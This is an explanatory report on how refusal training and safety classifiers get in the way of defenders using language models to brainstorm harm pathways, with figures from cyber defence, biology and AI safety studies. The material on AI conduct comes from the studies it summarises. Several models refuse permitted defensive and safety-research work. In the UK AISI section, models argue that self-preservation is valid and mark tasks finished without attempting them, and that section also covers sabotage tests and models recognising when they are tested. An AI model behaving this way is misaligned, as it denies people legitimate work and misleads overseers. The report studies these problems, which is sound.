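# Refusal Training as an Obstacle to Using Language Models for Defensive Harm Brainstorming

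## Why defenders ask language models to list ways of causing harm

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline requests its developer classes as harmful, such as requests for help with crimes, weapons or computer attacks. It also hinders people who ask about harm in order to prevent it: security engineers, safety researchers, and the government evaluators who test AI systems before release. Some of them now start a project by asking a language model for a long list of ways something could go wrong. If the model declines or answers vaguely, the list is shorter or weaker, which weakens the work they base on it.

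Harm brainstorming means listing many possible routes to a harm before judging which are plausible or serious. People who do this work try to keep the two steps separate because a route that looks silly at first may turn out to be the one nobody had guarded.

### Threat models and what falls outside them

Defenders use the list to build a threat model, a structured account of who or what could cause harm, by which pathways, and against which targets. A harm pathway is a sequence of steps by which an actor or an AI system could cause a specified harm. Threat modeling comes from computer security. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) describes the usual process, in which analysts draw a model of the system, identify threats with the help of a taxonomy, and rank the results. One widely used taxonomy, STRIDE, is named after six kinds of threat (spoofing,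 tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege). The analyst goes through a diagram of the system's data flows and asks which of the six could apply to each part. The whole process takes much manual effort and expert knowledge.

People who assess AI systems adopted threat modelling with one change. The term implies a threat actor, somebody who means harm, but *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that some AI risks have no clear actor of that kind. This is why the definition above includes "who or what".

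*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn a threat model into a test. The evaluator starts from the decision that the test should inform, writes the threat models, and narrows them to scenarios with particular targets and time frames. For each scenario, the evaluator works out which capability would make the critical difference to an attacker, then sets the level at which that capability counts as dangerous. In the paper's example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official is concerned only with insiders, who already know the place, so the evaluator leaves out outside reconnaissance and tests the ability to move from machine to machine inside the network. The danger level is code that does this and causes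 damage one time in ten.

Each step depends on the one before it. If a threat model omits a pathway to harm, evaluators don't derive a capability from it, set a danger level for that capability, or test the AI system for it. The evaluation still produces a result, which looks just as reliable as one based on a complete threat model.

Coverage is the share of important harm pathways that a threat model includes. If twelve pathways are important and the threat model includes nine of them, coverage is 75 per cent. In practice, analysts cannot measure coverage because they have no way to count the pathways they have missed, but they can still debate and improve it. Gekker and colleagues accept that defining every threat model beforehand is "often unfeasible" and recommend refining the set in rounds.

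Most existing safety tests cover only harms that somebody had already listed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, or standard tests. Of these, 170 cover only predefined risks, such as toxic language or familiar tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Another 33 search for new variants of risks that researchers already understand, and two address risks that nobody had foreseen. This is partly to be expected, since it is hard to write a fixed test for something you have not thought of. Still, only 72 of the benchmarks came with an account of their own blind spots.

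Developers' own procedures can have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores AI companies' published plans for managing severe risks, in part on whether the company looks for unknown risks. One framework scored 0 per cent on this criterion because it describes no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before release. Human experts do attack the model in tests, but only after it passes a capability threshold, and not expressly to find what the company missed. Outside reviewers can fill some of this gap. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers brainstormed their own pathways and found routes to severe harm that did not fit the developer's theory of what such harm requires.

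Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI have to think of harms that could occur. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* says they commit to identifying systemic risks by a structured process, developing scenarios for each, and running evaluations. The institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) quotes a further measure, under which those evaluations should include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours".

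### What a language model adds

People can list possible harms without a language model, but it is slow. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical threat-modelling session at 90 to 120 minutes, with people from several departments taking part, and most sizeable systems need more than one session. Many organisations skip the exercise or keep it for their most critical systems.

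Their own tool, built at Amazon Web Services, reads an application's source code, lists threats, and breaks each attacker's goal down into sub-goals and steps. A run took 9.2 minutes and cost $7.78 on average, and produced an average of 240 attack steps. A single request to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, took 6.9 minutes and cost $1.33, but produced only 87 steps on average. These prices exclude the experts who have to check the output, whose time costs as much as before. Even so, more defenders can afford a first list of threats at these prices.

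A second reason researchers use language models is to widen the range of harms they consider. Experts tend to have similar training and careers, and *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) cites research on how this can skew their view of what may go wrong. However, Allaham and Diakopoulos found that models tuned to follow instructions missed some categories of harm.

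A language model's training text covers combinations of fields that few people know. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses this breadth to look for ways an attacker could feed false data to a medical device with an AI component. The people who develop such devices know medicine and machine learning but often know little about security. The tool takes a description of the device and the equipment around it, looks up known weaknesses in a public database, and has a language model draft attack scenarios. On five devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared, the slowest run took a little over three minutes. The reported accuracy of the attack steps was 95.3 per cent, but this figure deserves some caution because another language model graded them. The search for known weaknesses was noisier, with a precision of 63.2 per cent.

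Defenders can also ask a model the same question ten times, and it will usually give ten somewhat different lists. Suppose a pathway has a one-in-five chance of appearing in any one list. If the lists are independent draws, its chance of appearing in at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If its chance per list is one in a hundred, the chance over ten lists is only about 10 per cent. Repetition therefore helps find pathways that a single list may miss by chance, but does little for those the model almost never proposes, whatever the reason.

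Lists produced this way still can't be trusted without review. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not by enough for reliable threat modelling. In the Amazon study, a panel of language models scored the tool's threat statements at 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. That is tolerable for brainstorming, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of a reader's time, but a missing suggestion can do far more harm. The Amazon tool does prompt a human reviewer to check for missing threats, which is the right check to make, but also the one a finished list helps with least.

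### A session about a hospital

In a hypothetical case, an analyst is preparing an evaluation of a new AI model. The people who will decide on its release want to know whether it would help a criminal gang disrupt a hospital, so the analyst has to work out what to test.

She first describes the hospital's network to a language model: patient records, laboratory and imaging systems, connected medical devices, building controls, backups, and the outside suppliers who can log in for maintenance. This detail matters because, as Hallajiyan and colleagues warn, naive prompting typically produces generic threats that nobody can trace to a particular component. She then describes the attacker, a ransom-seeking gang with moderate technical skill and no insider. Finally, she asks for twenty different ways the gang could disrupt patient care, with a line or two on each.

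A useful answer covers many different routes to harm. Some start with deceiving staff, and others with a supplier's access. They might make records unavailable, damage the backups, corrupt the data that a device relies on, or interfere with the building rather than the computers. The analyst then sorts the routes. If the model lists twenty, and four repeat another route in different words, three depend on equipment this hospital does not have, and five are beyond the gang's means, the analyst is left with eight.

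For each of the eight pathways, the analyst follows the chain that Gekker and colleagues describe and asks which part the gang would find hardest and whether an AI model could do it for them. Several pathways share the same hard part, so she needs perhaps five tests to cover all eight. If the model's answer had left out suppliers and she had not thought of them herself, there would be four tests, and nothing in the report would show the decision-makers that one was missing.

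### Naming, outlining and instructing

Requests about harm differ in how much they ask for, and three levels are worth keeping apart.

| Level of request | What the analyst asks for in the hospital case | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a type of harm | "Disruption through a supplier" | Making sure that a category is on the list |
| Outlining a pathway | The gang obtains a supplier's access, reaches the appointment system and makes it unavailable, and the hospital has to cancel operations | Judging whether the route is plausible and finding its hardest step |
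| Giving working instructions | The actual code, commands and settings for carrying out a step against a particular product | Testing whether an AI model can do the step |

Brainstorming mostly requires naming and outlining possible attacks. The analyst can discard a route that depends on missing equipment without seeing a command, and she can usually tell from an outline which step would stop the gang. The attack trees in the Amazon study have a similar level of detail. In the published example, the steps name an action, such as listing the tables in a database, but don't explain how to do it.

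On testing, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that assessing certain hazards requires evaluators to elicit potentially dangerous capabilities from the system itself. In the infrastructure example, the danger level is damaging code that works one time in ten. Evaluators can't tell whether a model reaches that level without asking it for the code and running it somewhere safe. If the model refuses, it scores zero, and they can't tell from the score whether it lacks the ability or withheld the answer.

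An outline with enough detail becomes a set of instructions, and the "detailed steps" that Hallajiyan and colleagues asked their models for lie somewhere in between. But the distinction matters a good deal in arguments about access, because an attacker needs full instructions for one route that works, while a defender needs as many routes as possible and can often stop at the outline. That is a reason for developers to be freer with names and outlines than with instructions. It does not settle the matter, because an outline also helps a novice who doesn't know where to begin, and an analyst who has finished her list will soon ask for the code.

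### The defender's question reads like the attacker's

Refusal training changes the model itself, and many developers also add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens prompts or outputs and can block or reroute them. For testing, a developer may also keep a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with all requests, including harmful ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes this level of access as having "no harmlessness fine-tuning and no filters". Most defenders don't have this access and use the same model as everyone else.

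That model has to respond based on the text it receives. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied requests from student teams defending live computer systems in a sanctioned competition. In one example, a defender asks how a piece of malware stays on a machine. An attacker who wanted to copy the technique would use the same words. The three models in the study refused, deflected or gave only generic guidance on about one in eight of the defenders' requests.

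The hospital prompt is an even harder case because a gang planning a real attack could send it word for word. It names a vulnerable target, describes a criminal gang, and asks for twenty ways to disrupt patient care. The analyst can add that she works for an evaluation team and has permission, but the gang could make the same claim. Her employer, her contract and her intended use of the list distinguish her from the gang, but the model can't verify any of them from the prompt.

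## When and why safety-trained models decline defensive requests

The hospital analyst's request can fail at four stages. The developer's policy may forbid it. If the policy allows it, the examples in refusal training may still have taught the model to decline, or the model may generalise badly from those examples to a prompt they don't cover. Finally, a safety classifier may block the prompt or the reply. The analyst usually sees only that she didn't get her list, so she can't tell where the request failed or what would help.

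### From the policy to the classifier

A policy sets out which requests the developer regards as harmful. If it forbids the analyst's request, the developer intended the refusal. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the policy allows. Even specialists find that line hard to draw. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked three security experts to rate 430 requests for a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that a software flaw is real. The experts rated how much work would remain before somebody could turn a correct answer into an attack, using a four-level scale that ran from demonstrations that only trigger the bug (level 1) to those that achieve the attacker's aim, or would after trivial changes (level 4).

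Two experts rating the same request chose the same level 52.5 per cent of the time. They agreed 82.4 per cent of the time on whether it belonged in the lower or upper half of the scale, which is how the main analysis separates safe requests from risky ones. A policy also has to rest on this distinction, and roughly one pair of ratings in six disagreed on it. Still, the scale seems to track real danger. When the researchers gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), level 4 demonstrations and asked for full attacks, it succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without the demonstrations. Level 3 demonstrations produced a smaller gain, from 14 to 17 of 24 tasks.

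Refusal training turns the policy into examples. Broadly, the developer rewards the model for declining forbidden prompts and answering ordinary ones. No set of examples can include every legitimate request that resembles a forbidden one, so the model's behavior depends heavily on which examples the developer chooses. Attackers often claim to be security researchers, and if many of the harmful prompts contain that claim, the model may learn to treat the claim itself as a sign that a request is harmful. Campbell and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for a result described below, but they did not test it.

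The model learns a general tendency to refuse from the examples, and this tendency is sensitive to wording. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, summarises earlier research showing that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal, and that the model encodes its assessment of harmfulness separately. Rewording a prompt can change whether the model refuses, even if the content stays the same. A model could therefore refuse a request that it does not internally assess as harmful.

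Whether a model refuses also depends partly on chance. In August 2026 Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six commercial models, then sent the refused ones four more times, except those from the openly harmful sets. Every model refused some prompts on one try and answered them on another, with the number of such prompts ranging from 9 to 144 per model. A defender whose request is refused may therefore get an answer by asking again.

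Asking again is less likely to help when a safety classifier blocks a request than when the model itself refuses. Jordan counted blocks by the provider's classifiers separately from the models' refusals because nothing the user says in the conversation can reverse the blocks. Retraining the model doesn't remove them either, since the classifier is a separate system with its own errors.

Defences that developers and their customers add around a model can also make it refuse safe prompts. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measured how often several such defences led to full or partial refusals. In one setting, Google's Gemma model with a defence called Self-Defend fully refused more than half the prompts in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound unsafe. Defences based on fixed rules, such as a filter for statistically unusual text, were the most prone to over-refusal. The same defence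 could cause many refusals with one model and few with another.

### What a refusal looks like

Models sometimes refuse a request without saying so. For example, a school librarian who wants to stop books going missing might ask a model for every way a pupil could take one without borrowing it.

| Form | What the model does | What the librarian gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | Declines and offers nothing else | "I can't help with that." |
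| Soft refusal | Declines with an explanation, or deflects | A suggestion that she consult a library security professional |
| Degraded answer | Appears to comply but withholds the specific or useful part | Ten entries like "taking advantage of weak procedures", none of which names a procedure |
| Silent omission | Leaves items off without saying so | Nine specific entries, and nothing about peeling off the security tag |

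The librarian notices a hard refusal at once, and a degraded answer as soon as she tries to use it. If an answer leaves out the security tag, she won't notice unless she has already thought of it herself. Even then, she can't tell whether the model withheld the idea or failed to come up with it.

Researchers have the same difficulty, because most of them detect refusals by searching replies for telltale phrases. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents (models that act through software tools) on security tasks, is typical. It counts a turn as a refusal if the agent takes no action and its text matches an item on a list of apologies, statements of inability and policy phrases, or if the provider reports that a content filter intervened. The study calls its text detector a heuristic. A reply that silently omits material contains none of the listed phrases, so this method misses it.

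On one of the study's two benchmarks, the main score counts an attempt that ends in a refusal as a failure, so it doesn't distinguish refusing a task from being unable to do it.

### The cyber defence competition

Campbell and colleagues give detailed figures for real defensive work, based on 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US student contest in which professionals play the attackers. Everyone who wrote a prompt was a defender authorized to do the work.

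Overall, the models refused 291 of the prompts, or 12.2 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2 per cent and Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 per cent.

Refusal rates varied widely by type of task. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests for help with system hardening (closing off weaknesses in a computer's settings), 34.3 per cent with malware analysis, 22.7 per cent with vulnerability assessment and 18.9 per cent with incident response. They refused no requests for help with reading logs, a task that involves little talk of attacks.

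Refusal rates also varied with vocabulary. The researchers listed eleven words that attackers commonly use, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Prompts containing at least one of these words were refused 30.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.2 per cent for the rest.

In this data, models refused more often when students said they had permission, though one might expect the opposite. The refusal rate was 21.8 per cent when students mentioned the competition, said they were on the defending team or otherwise claimed authorization, compared with 11.6 per cent when they didn't. When refused prompts were rewritten to remove the claim but keep the technical request, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 per cent. The rate was highest, at 50 per cent, when a prompt combined a claim of authorization with attack vocabulary.

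In the published example, a user asked for a program to try default passwords on every web application on a network. The program was for a competition try-out, "to train our cyber athletes", and Llama refused. In the rewritten prompt, the user asked for the same program for a "cybersecurity challenge", to "enhance our skills", and Llama answered.

In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a Scale AI blog post about the company's own study, Campbell (2026) reports that models seemed somewhat more willing to assist when the defender described an attack already causing damage. This advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorization.

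A rough calculation from the published rates shows that some of these comparisons rest on few prompts. Refusal rates of 30.5 per cent with attack vocabulary, 11.2 per cent without it and 12.2 per cent overall imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained any of the eleven words. The same method gives between 120 and 150 prompts with a claim of authorization. The drop from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent therefore comes from ten or twelve prompts, and the 50 per cent figure comes from about ten prompts, five of them refused. The vocabulary effect is still well beyond chance, but the evidence that claims of authorization backfire is much weaker than the percentages suggest.

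### Why keywords explain so few refusals

Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts the models would refuse. One predictor used only the presence of attack vocabulary and claims of authorization. Another used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings get similar numbers.

A predictor's AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The embeddings had an AUC of 0.827, compared with 0.572 for vocabulary and authorization together and 0.623 for knowing only which of the three models had received the prompt.

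This is compatible with the finding that attack vocabulary nearly triples the refusal rate, because few prompts contain that vocabulary. If about 120 prompts contained it and 30.5 per cent of those were refused, they account for about 37 of the 291 refusals. The other refused prompts, about seven in eight, contained none of the eleven words. About nine in ten of all prompts had neither the vocabulary nor a claim of authorization. A predictor that uses only those two features cannot rank these prompts against one another, whereas the embedding provides information about every prompt.

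Refused prompts also tend to be similar in meaning. The researchers compared each refused prompt with the ten others closest to it in meaning. The models had refused 32.7 per cent of these neighbours, against 12.3 per cent of the neighbours of answered prompts. The researchers suggest that the models have learned a region of meaning close to harmful content and tend to refuse whatever falls inside it. Defenders' prompts fall there because defenders have to discuss attacks. If they are right, avoiding the word "exploit" won't help a defender much, because the subject of the question is still the same.

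The region can't be very solid, however, because the models answered two-thirds of the neighbours of refused prompts. Campbell and colleagues do not settle what its boundary represents. Their conclusion that the models fail to reason about intent goes further than the data allow, because every prompt came from a defender and the study therefore can't show whether the models would have refused attackers more often.

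### How reliable the competition figures are

All three models date from 2024, and their developers have replaced them several times since. The figures are evidence of the problem and the form it takes, but they are a poor guide to how often current models refuse.

Most of the comparisons are also observational. The students chose their own words, and those who asked for riskier things may have been more likely both to use attack vocabulary and to explain that they had permission. The rewriting test is closer to an experiment, but the researchers do not report resending the original prompts as a control. Jordan found that models sometimes answer a prompt they had refused the first time, so some of the rewritten prompts might have been answered in their original wording.

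The detector is a further problem because it flagged any reply that contained a phrase from a list. The list includes "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", and a helpful answer about malware could easily contain either. This may have inflated the refusal rates for the tasks that appear to fare worst. But the detector would have counted a degraded answer as help if it contained none of the phrases.

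To check the detector, three of the researchers read 200 replies. By majority vote they judged 35 per cent to be refusals, while the detector had flagged 50 per cent. The researchers conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. The same correction can't be applied directly to the headline figure, because the 200 replies were evidently not a typical sample. The detector flagged half of them but only 12.2 per cent of the whole.

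According to the paper, the 12.2 per cent combines hard refusals, soft refusals and degraded answers. Campbell's blog post instead calls it "outright refusal" and says that degraded answers would push the figure higher. The paper is the better authority because it describes the method, so the rate of outright refusal was presumably lower than 12.2 per cent.

### Models that declined to help with safety research

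The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, came across another kind of refusal while testing whether models would secretly sabotage AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model played the user and supplied tool results. Some tasks had safety-related aims, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report its users to the authorities without good reason. Others had ordinary aims, such as improving performance in mathematics.

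The institute found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused the work openly. OpenAI's GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often.

The models gave three main reasons for declining. Sometimes they objected to the aim of the research, arguing for instance that self-preservation is valid in certain circumstances, or that a model should be free to report wrongdoing. When the task involved changing the model doing the work, they said an AI system should not take part in its own training without proper human oversight. They also called some tasks too broad because the changes would affect models already in use. In these cases they might offer recommendations and leave the work to people, which is a soft refusal.

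A model's stated reason for refusing may not be the actual cause, but the institute could check this because it varied the tasks. Telling the model that the research concerned a different model did not change the overall refusal rate. Replacing the safety aims with ordinary ones reduced refusals considerably. The purpose of the research therefore mattered more than which model's training it affected.

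These subjects matter to people who study AI risk, such as an evaluator who asks a model how an AI system might escape its overseers, although the institute did not test that request. They have little to do with weapons or crime, the usual subjects of refusal training.

The scenarios overstate how often safety researchers would encounter refusals, because the institute picked safety aims that had already produced unusual behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Opus 4.5. Still, its staff encountered two refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text that described test scenarios involving deception. It also declined to help edit transcripts so that a model under test would report being in real use. Sonnet 4.5 complied with the transcript request after a researcher added a file of questions and answers explaining why the work was important, but Opus 4.5 Preview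 refused even with the file. So an explanation can help, despite the competition results, but whether it does depends on the model.

When working without a user, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview frequently used a tool to report that the task was finished without having attempted it. After two or three automatic reminders, they sometimes reconsidered and started work. Without such reminders, this kind of refusal could look like a completed task in an automated process.

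UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a follow-up from April 2026 with a very different result. The institute ran 297 scenarios on four newer Claude models, this time always without a user. The two most recent models, Mythos Preview and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7, refused close to zero times. In the paper of the same title, Kirk, Souly and colleagues add that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. The work may have been too difficult, or the models may have given degraded answers, which a count of refusals would miss.

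Models may behave better when they recognise a test, and these models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. This is a reason for caution, though test recognition probably doesn't explain the whole change. In the earlier study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be being tested in 26.5 per cent of cases, or 36.3 per cent when it reasoned before answering, and it still refused frequently.

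### Studies in which ordinary models answered

Models often comply even with requests that sound alarming. The threat-modelling tool that Leo and colleagues built at Amazon Web Services runs on standard Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that refused to format a piece of text for AISI. The tool produced 84 threat statements and 100 attack trees for seven applications. For one of them, a healthcare analytics system, it set out 270 steps across 14 trees. This is fairly close to what the hospital analyst requested, except that the tool starts from the source code of an application the user owns and proposes a countermeasure for each type of attack.

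Leo and colleagues do not report whether the model refused anything. Each application received its full twelve threat statements, so refusals can't have been a serious obstacle at that step. But the tool checks the format of each output and retries up to twice per stage if the check fails. A refusal would normally fail the check and trigger a retry, so it would not appear in the final output. The model could also have omitted individual threats unnoticed, because the tool checks only the format.

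Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to reconstruct attack graphs, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker could take from a first foothold to a target. The seven scenarios included ransomware, theft of payment card data and an intrusion into an industrial control system. Each model attempted every scenario four times, with less background each time. The researchers don't mention refusals, but all 112 requests produced a graph, so none ended in a refusal.

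The graphs were mostly plausible. The attack paths scored an average of 9.11 out of 10 for quality when the models had a full description of the scenario, and 8.54 when they had only the names of the security controls and the size of the graph. The same four models graded the paths, so the scores may be inflated, but deliberately vague answers would have been unlikely to score this high.

Older models did more than write outlines. In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) connected language models to practice machines with known weaknesses and let them try to gain administrator access. GPT-4-Turbo succeeded on 33 to 83 per cent of the weaknesses, depending on how much help it had, which it could hardly have done if it had refused most of the work. This result is weak evidence about today's models, because developers have had more reason to restrict models as their abilities have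 grown.

This literature also has a selection effect. Researchers who want to study attack graphs need a model that will generate them, and if one model kept refusing, they would probably reword the request or switch models. Such studies show that a defender can often get an answer, but not how many attempts it takes.

### Level of detail, domain and model version

The Amazon tool and the attack-graph study asked mostly for names and outlines. Results differ when the request is for something that works. In late 2026, Saebo and colleagues gave ten leading models real software flaws and asked, in separate sessions, for an explanation of each flaw, a proof of concept and a working attack. They class explanations and low-level proofs of concept as safe, and everything else as risky.

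Five of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, refused every risky request and between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe ones. The other two closed models answered some risky requests but were poor at telling low-risk proofs of concept from high-risk ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. On the subset of tasks that the researchers could check, they solved 62 to 68 per cent of the safe tasks and 59 to 64 per cent of the risky ones.

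So none of the ten models was both careful and useful. Defenders could get help from an open-weight model, but so could attackers, which is one reason Campbell and colleagues believe refusals burden defenders more than attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Saebo and colleagues, leading models refused to help with critical parts of the defence, so the company turned to open-weight models that it ran itself.

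Asking for less detail can avoid almost all refusals. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic; 263 were no longer refused. This is encouraging for a defender who only wants to understand how an attack works. The implications for harm brainstorming are less clear, because Jordan also counts any analysis of weaknesses that somebody could act on as usable content. A list of twenty ways to disrupt a hospital arguably qualifies, even without instructions.

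Refusal rates also differ between fields. In biology, *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening genetic sequences for danger, a purely defensive task, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37. Both therefore left nearly half the set unscreened, including most of the sequences that screening is meant to catch. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused none of the 200, and DeepSeek V4 Flash refused none in its 141 recorded calls.

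Military questions produced far fewer refusals. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark on military rules, Qwen 3 Next refused 1.7 per cent of the questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 1.1 per cent. These refusals tended to fall on the most consequential questions, such as when soldiers may engage a target or how they must treat detainees. A low average can therefore understate how often models refuse the questions where an answer matters most.

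Newer models do not consistently refuse more or less often than older ones. In safety research, Claude Opus 4.1 refused rarely, Opus 4.5 Preview often, and Mythos Preview almost never. In biology, the older and smaller Haiku 4.5 was the Claude model that complied. In cyber security, the refusal rates of 28 to 62 per cent from late 2026 are much higher than the 12.2 per cent for the models of 2024, but the two studies used different tasks and definitions, so they don't establish a trend.

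General tests of over-refusal are not much help in predicting whether models will refuse defensive requests. Jordan found that current models answer nearly all of the harmless prompts in the older tests, yet in the same year leading models were refusing a large share of safe security work. Even a test of defensive requests goes out of date quickly, because developers can change the model behind a name. Eight of the nine model names in Jordan's study do not refer to a fixed version, so a defender who sends the same prompt a month later may get a different result.

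## How refusals change which pathways are proposed

Models refuse requests on some subjects more often than others, so refusals change the contents of an analyst's list of pathways as well as its length. In the cyber defence competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, models often refused requests about system hardening but never refused requests about reading logs. If a model refused every kind of request equally often, refusals would only shorten the list, and the analyst could make up the difference by asking more times.

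### The selection effect

Suppose the analyst sorts the ways of disrupting a hospital into classes and asks the model for one pathway at a time. Let pᵢ be the probability that a model without refusals would propose a pathway from class i, and cᵢ the probability that the safety-trained model lets such a pathway through. Each request then produces a pathway from class i with probability pᵢcᵢ, and the class's share of the final list is

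pᵢcᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ

where the sum covers all the classes. If cᵢ is the same for every class, it cancels out and the shares stay as they were. If it differs, the list has too many pathways from the classes that the model lets through easily and too few from the rest.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Class of pathway | p | c | p × c | Share of the final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 | 50.3% |
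| Misusing a supplier's access | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 35.8% |
| Destroying backups | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 13.2% |
| Corrupting the data a medical device relies on | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.7% |

The medical device class falls from 10 per cent of the proposals to about 0.7 per cent of those that survive refusal. If the analyst makes 50 independent requests, her chance of seeing this class at least once falls from about 99.5 per cent (1 − 0.90⁵⁰) to about 22 per cent (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). She would need about 1,050 requests to get back to 99.5 per cent.

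The skew is most harmful when cᵢ falls as severity rises, as it does here. Suppose the four classes have severity scores, also invented, of 1, 2, 5 and 20. The average score is 4.0 before filtering and 2.0 after, so the threats look half as severe. In general, filtering changes the average severity by Cov(s, c) / c̄, where s is severity, c̄ is the overall proportion of proposals let through, and the covariance is over the unfiltered proposals. This change is negative whenever more severe pathways tend to have a lower chance of getting through.

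The formula treats each pathway separately, but a request for twenty pathways at once can fail because of one of them. Suppose a safety classifier blocks any reply that mentions corrupting medical device data. If each pathway has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning it, a list of twenty has a 12 per cent chance of not mentioning it (0.90²⁰), so about seven requests in eight fail. An analyst who keeps trying will eventually get a full list, but it will never include that pathway.

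### How much the pass rates differ

The most detailed figures come from biology. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions and sorted them into three tiers: topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, research with notable potential for misuse, and harmless biology, including some that sounds risky.

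Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent of the questions in the two risky tiers and answered 76.3 per cent of the harmless ones. In the formula, c is therefore about 0.04 for the risky questions and 0.76 for the harmless ones, so the 0.05 in the invented example is not extreme. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6 per cent of the risky questions, so its refusals would distort a list far less.

Marshall and colleagues consider refusals in the risky tiers correct for general users. Refusal training that works as intended therefore produces the most harmful kind of skew. As a model gets better at telling severe requests from mild ones, its refusals remove more of the severe pathways from a list.

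However, pass rates don't fall smoothly as severity rises. Most of the models answered every question on one theme in the most dangerous tier (the paper doesn't name the theme, for safety). An analyst therefore can't correct her list by assuming that refusals have removed pathways equally from all the severe classes.

These were direct questions, and many of them asked for practical detail. Models might refuse less often if asked only to name or outline pathways. But Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, and brainstorming consists largely of conceptual questions.

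### Visible and invisible gaps

If the analyst asks about each part of the hospital in turn and the model openly refuses to discuss medical devices, she knows which part of her threat model is empty. She learns less from a refusal if she asked only for "one way to disrupt the hospital". In the invented example, a model that refused openly would refuse about 12 of her 50 requests. About 39 per cent of those refusals would concern medical devices, but she could not know that.

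Degraded answers and silent omissions leave no such sign. If the model replaced each omitted pathway with another, a list of twenty would still have twenty entries, but an average of only 0.13 would involve medical devices, compared with two in an unfiltered list.

Researchers have measured open refusals and silent omissions mainly for political topics. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Open refusals made up 3.3 per cent of the answers. They also counted an omission when a model left out a fact, such as an accusation of a crime, that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned. In one group of developed countries, the models agreed on such an accusation for 310 figures, and GPT-4o left it out for 9 per cent of them.

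Refusals and omissions rarely occurred together. Wenxiaoyan, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, seldom refused to discuss Chinese politicians but often left out information about them. A low refusal rate is therefore not evidence that a model's answers are complete. Some of the omissions may be due to brevity, because the models with the highest omission rates also gave shorter answers, and Noels and colleagues did not correct for length.

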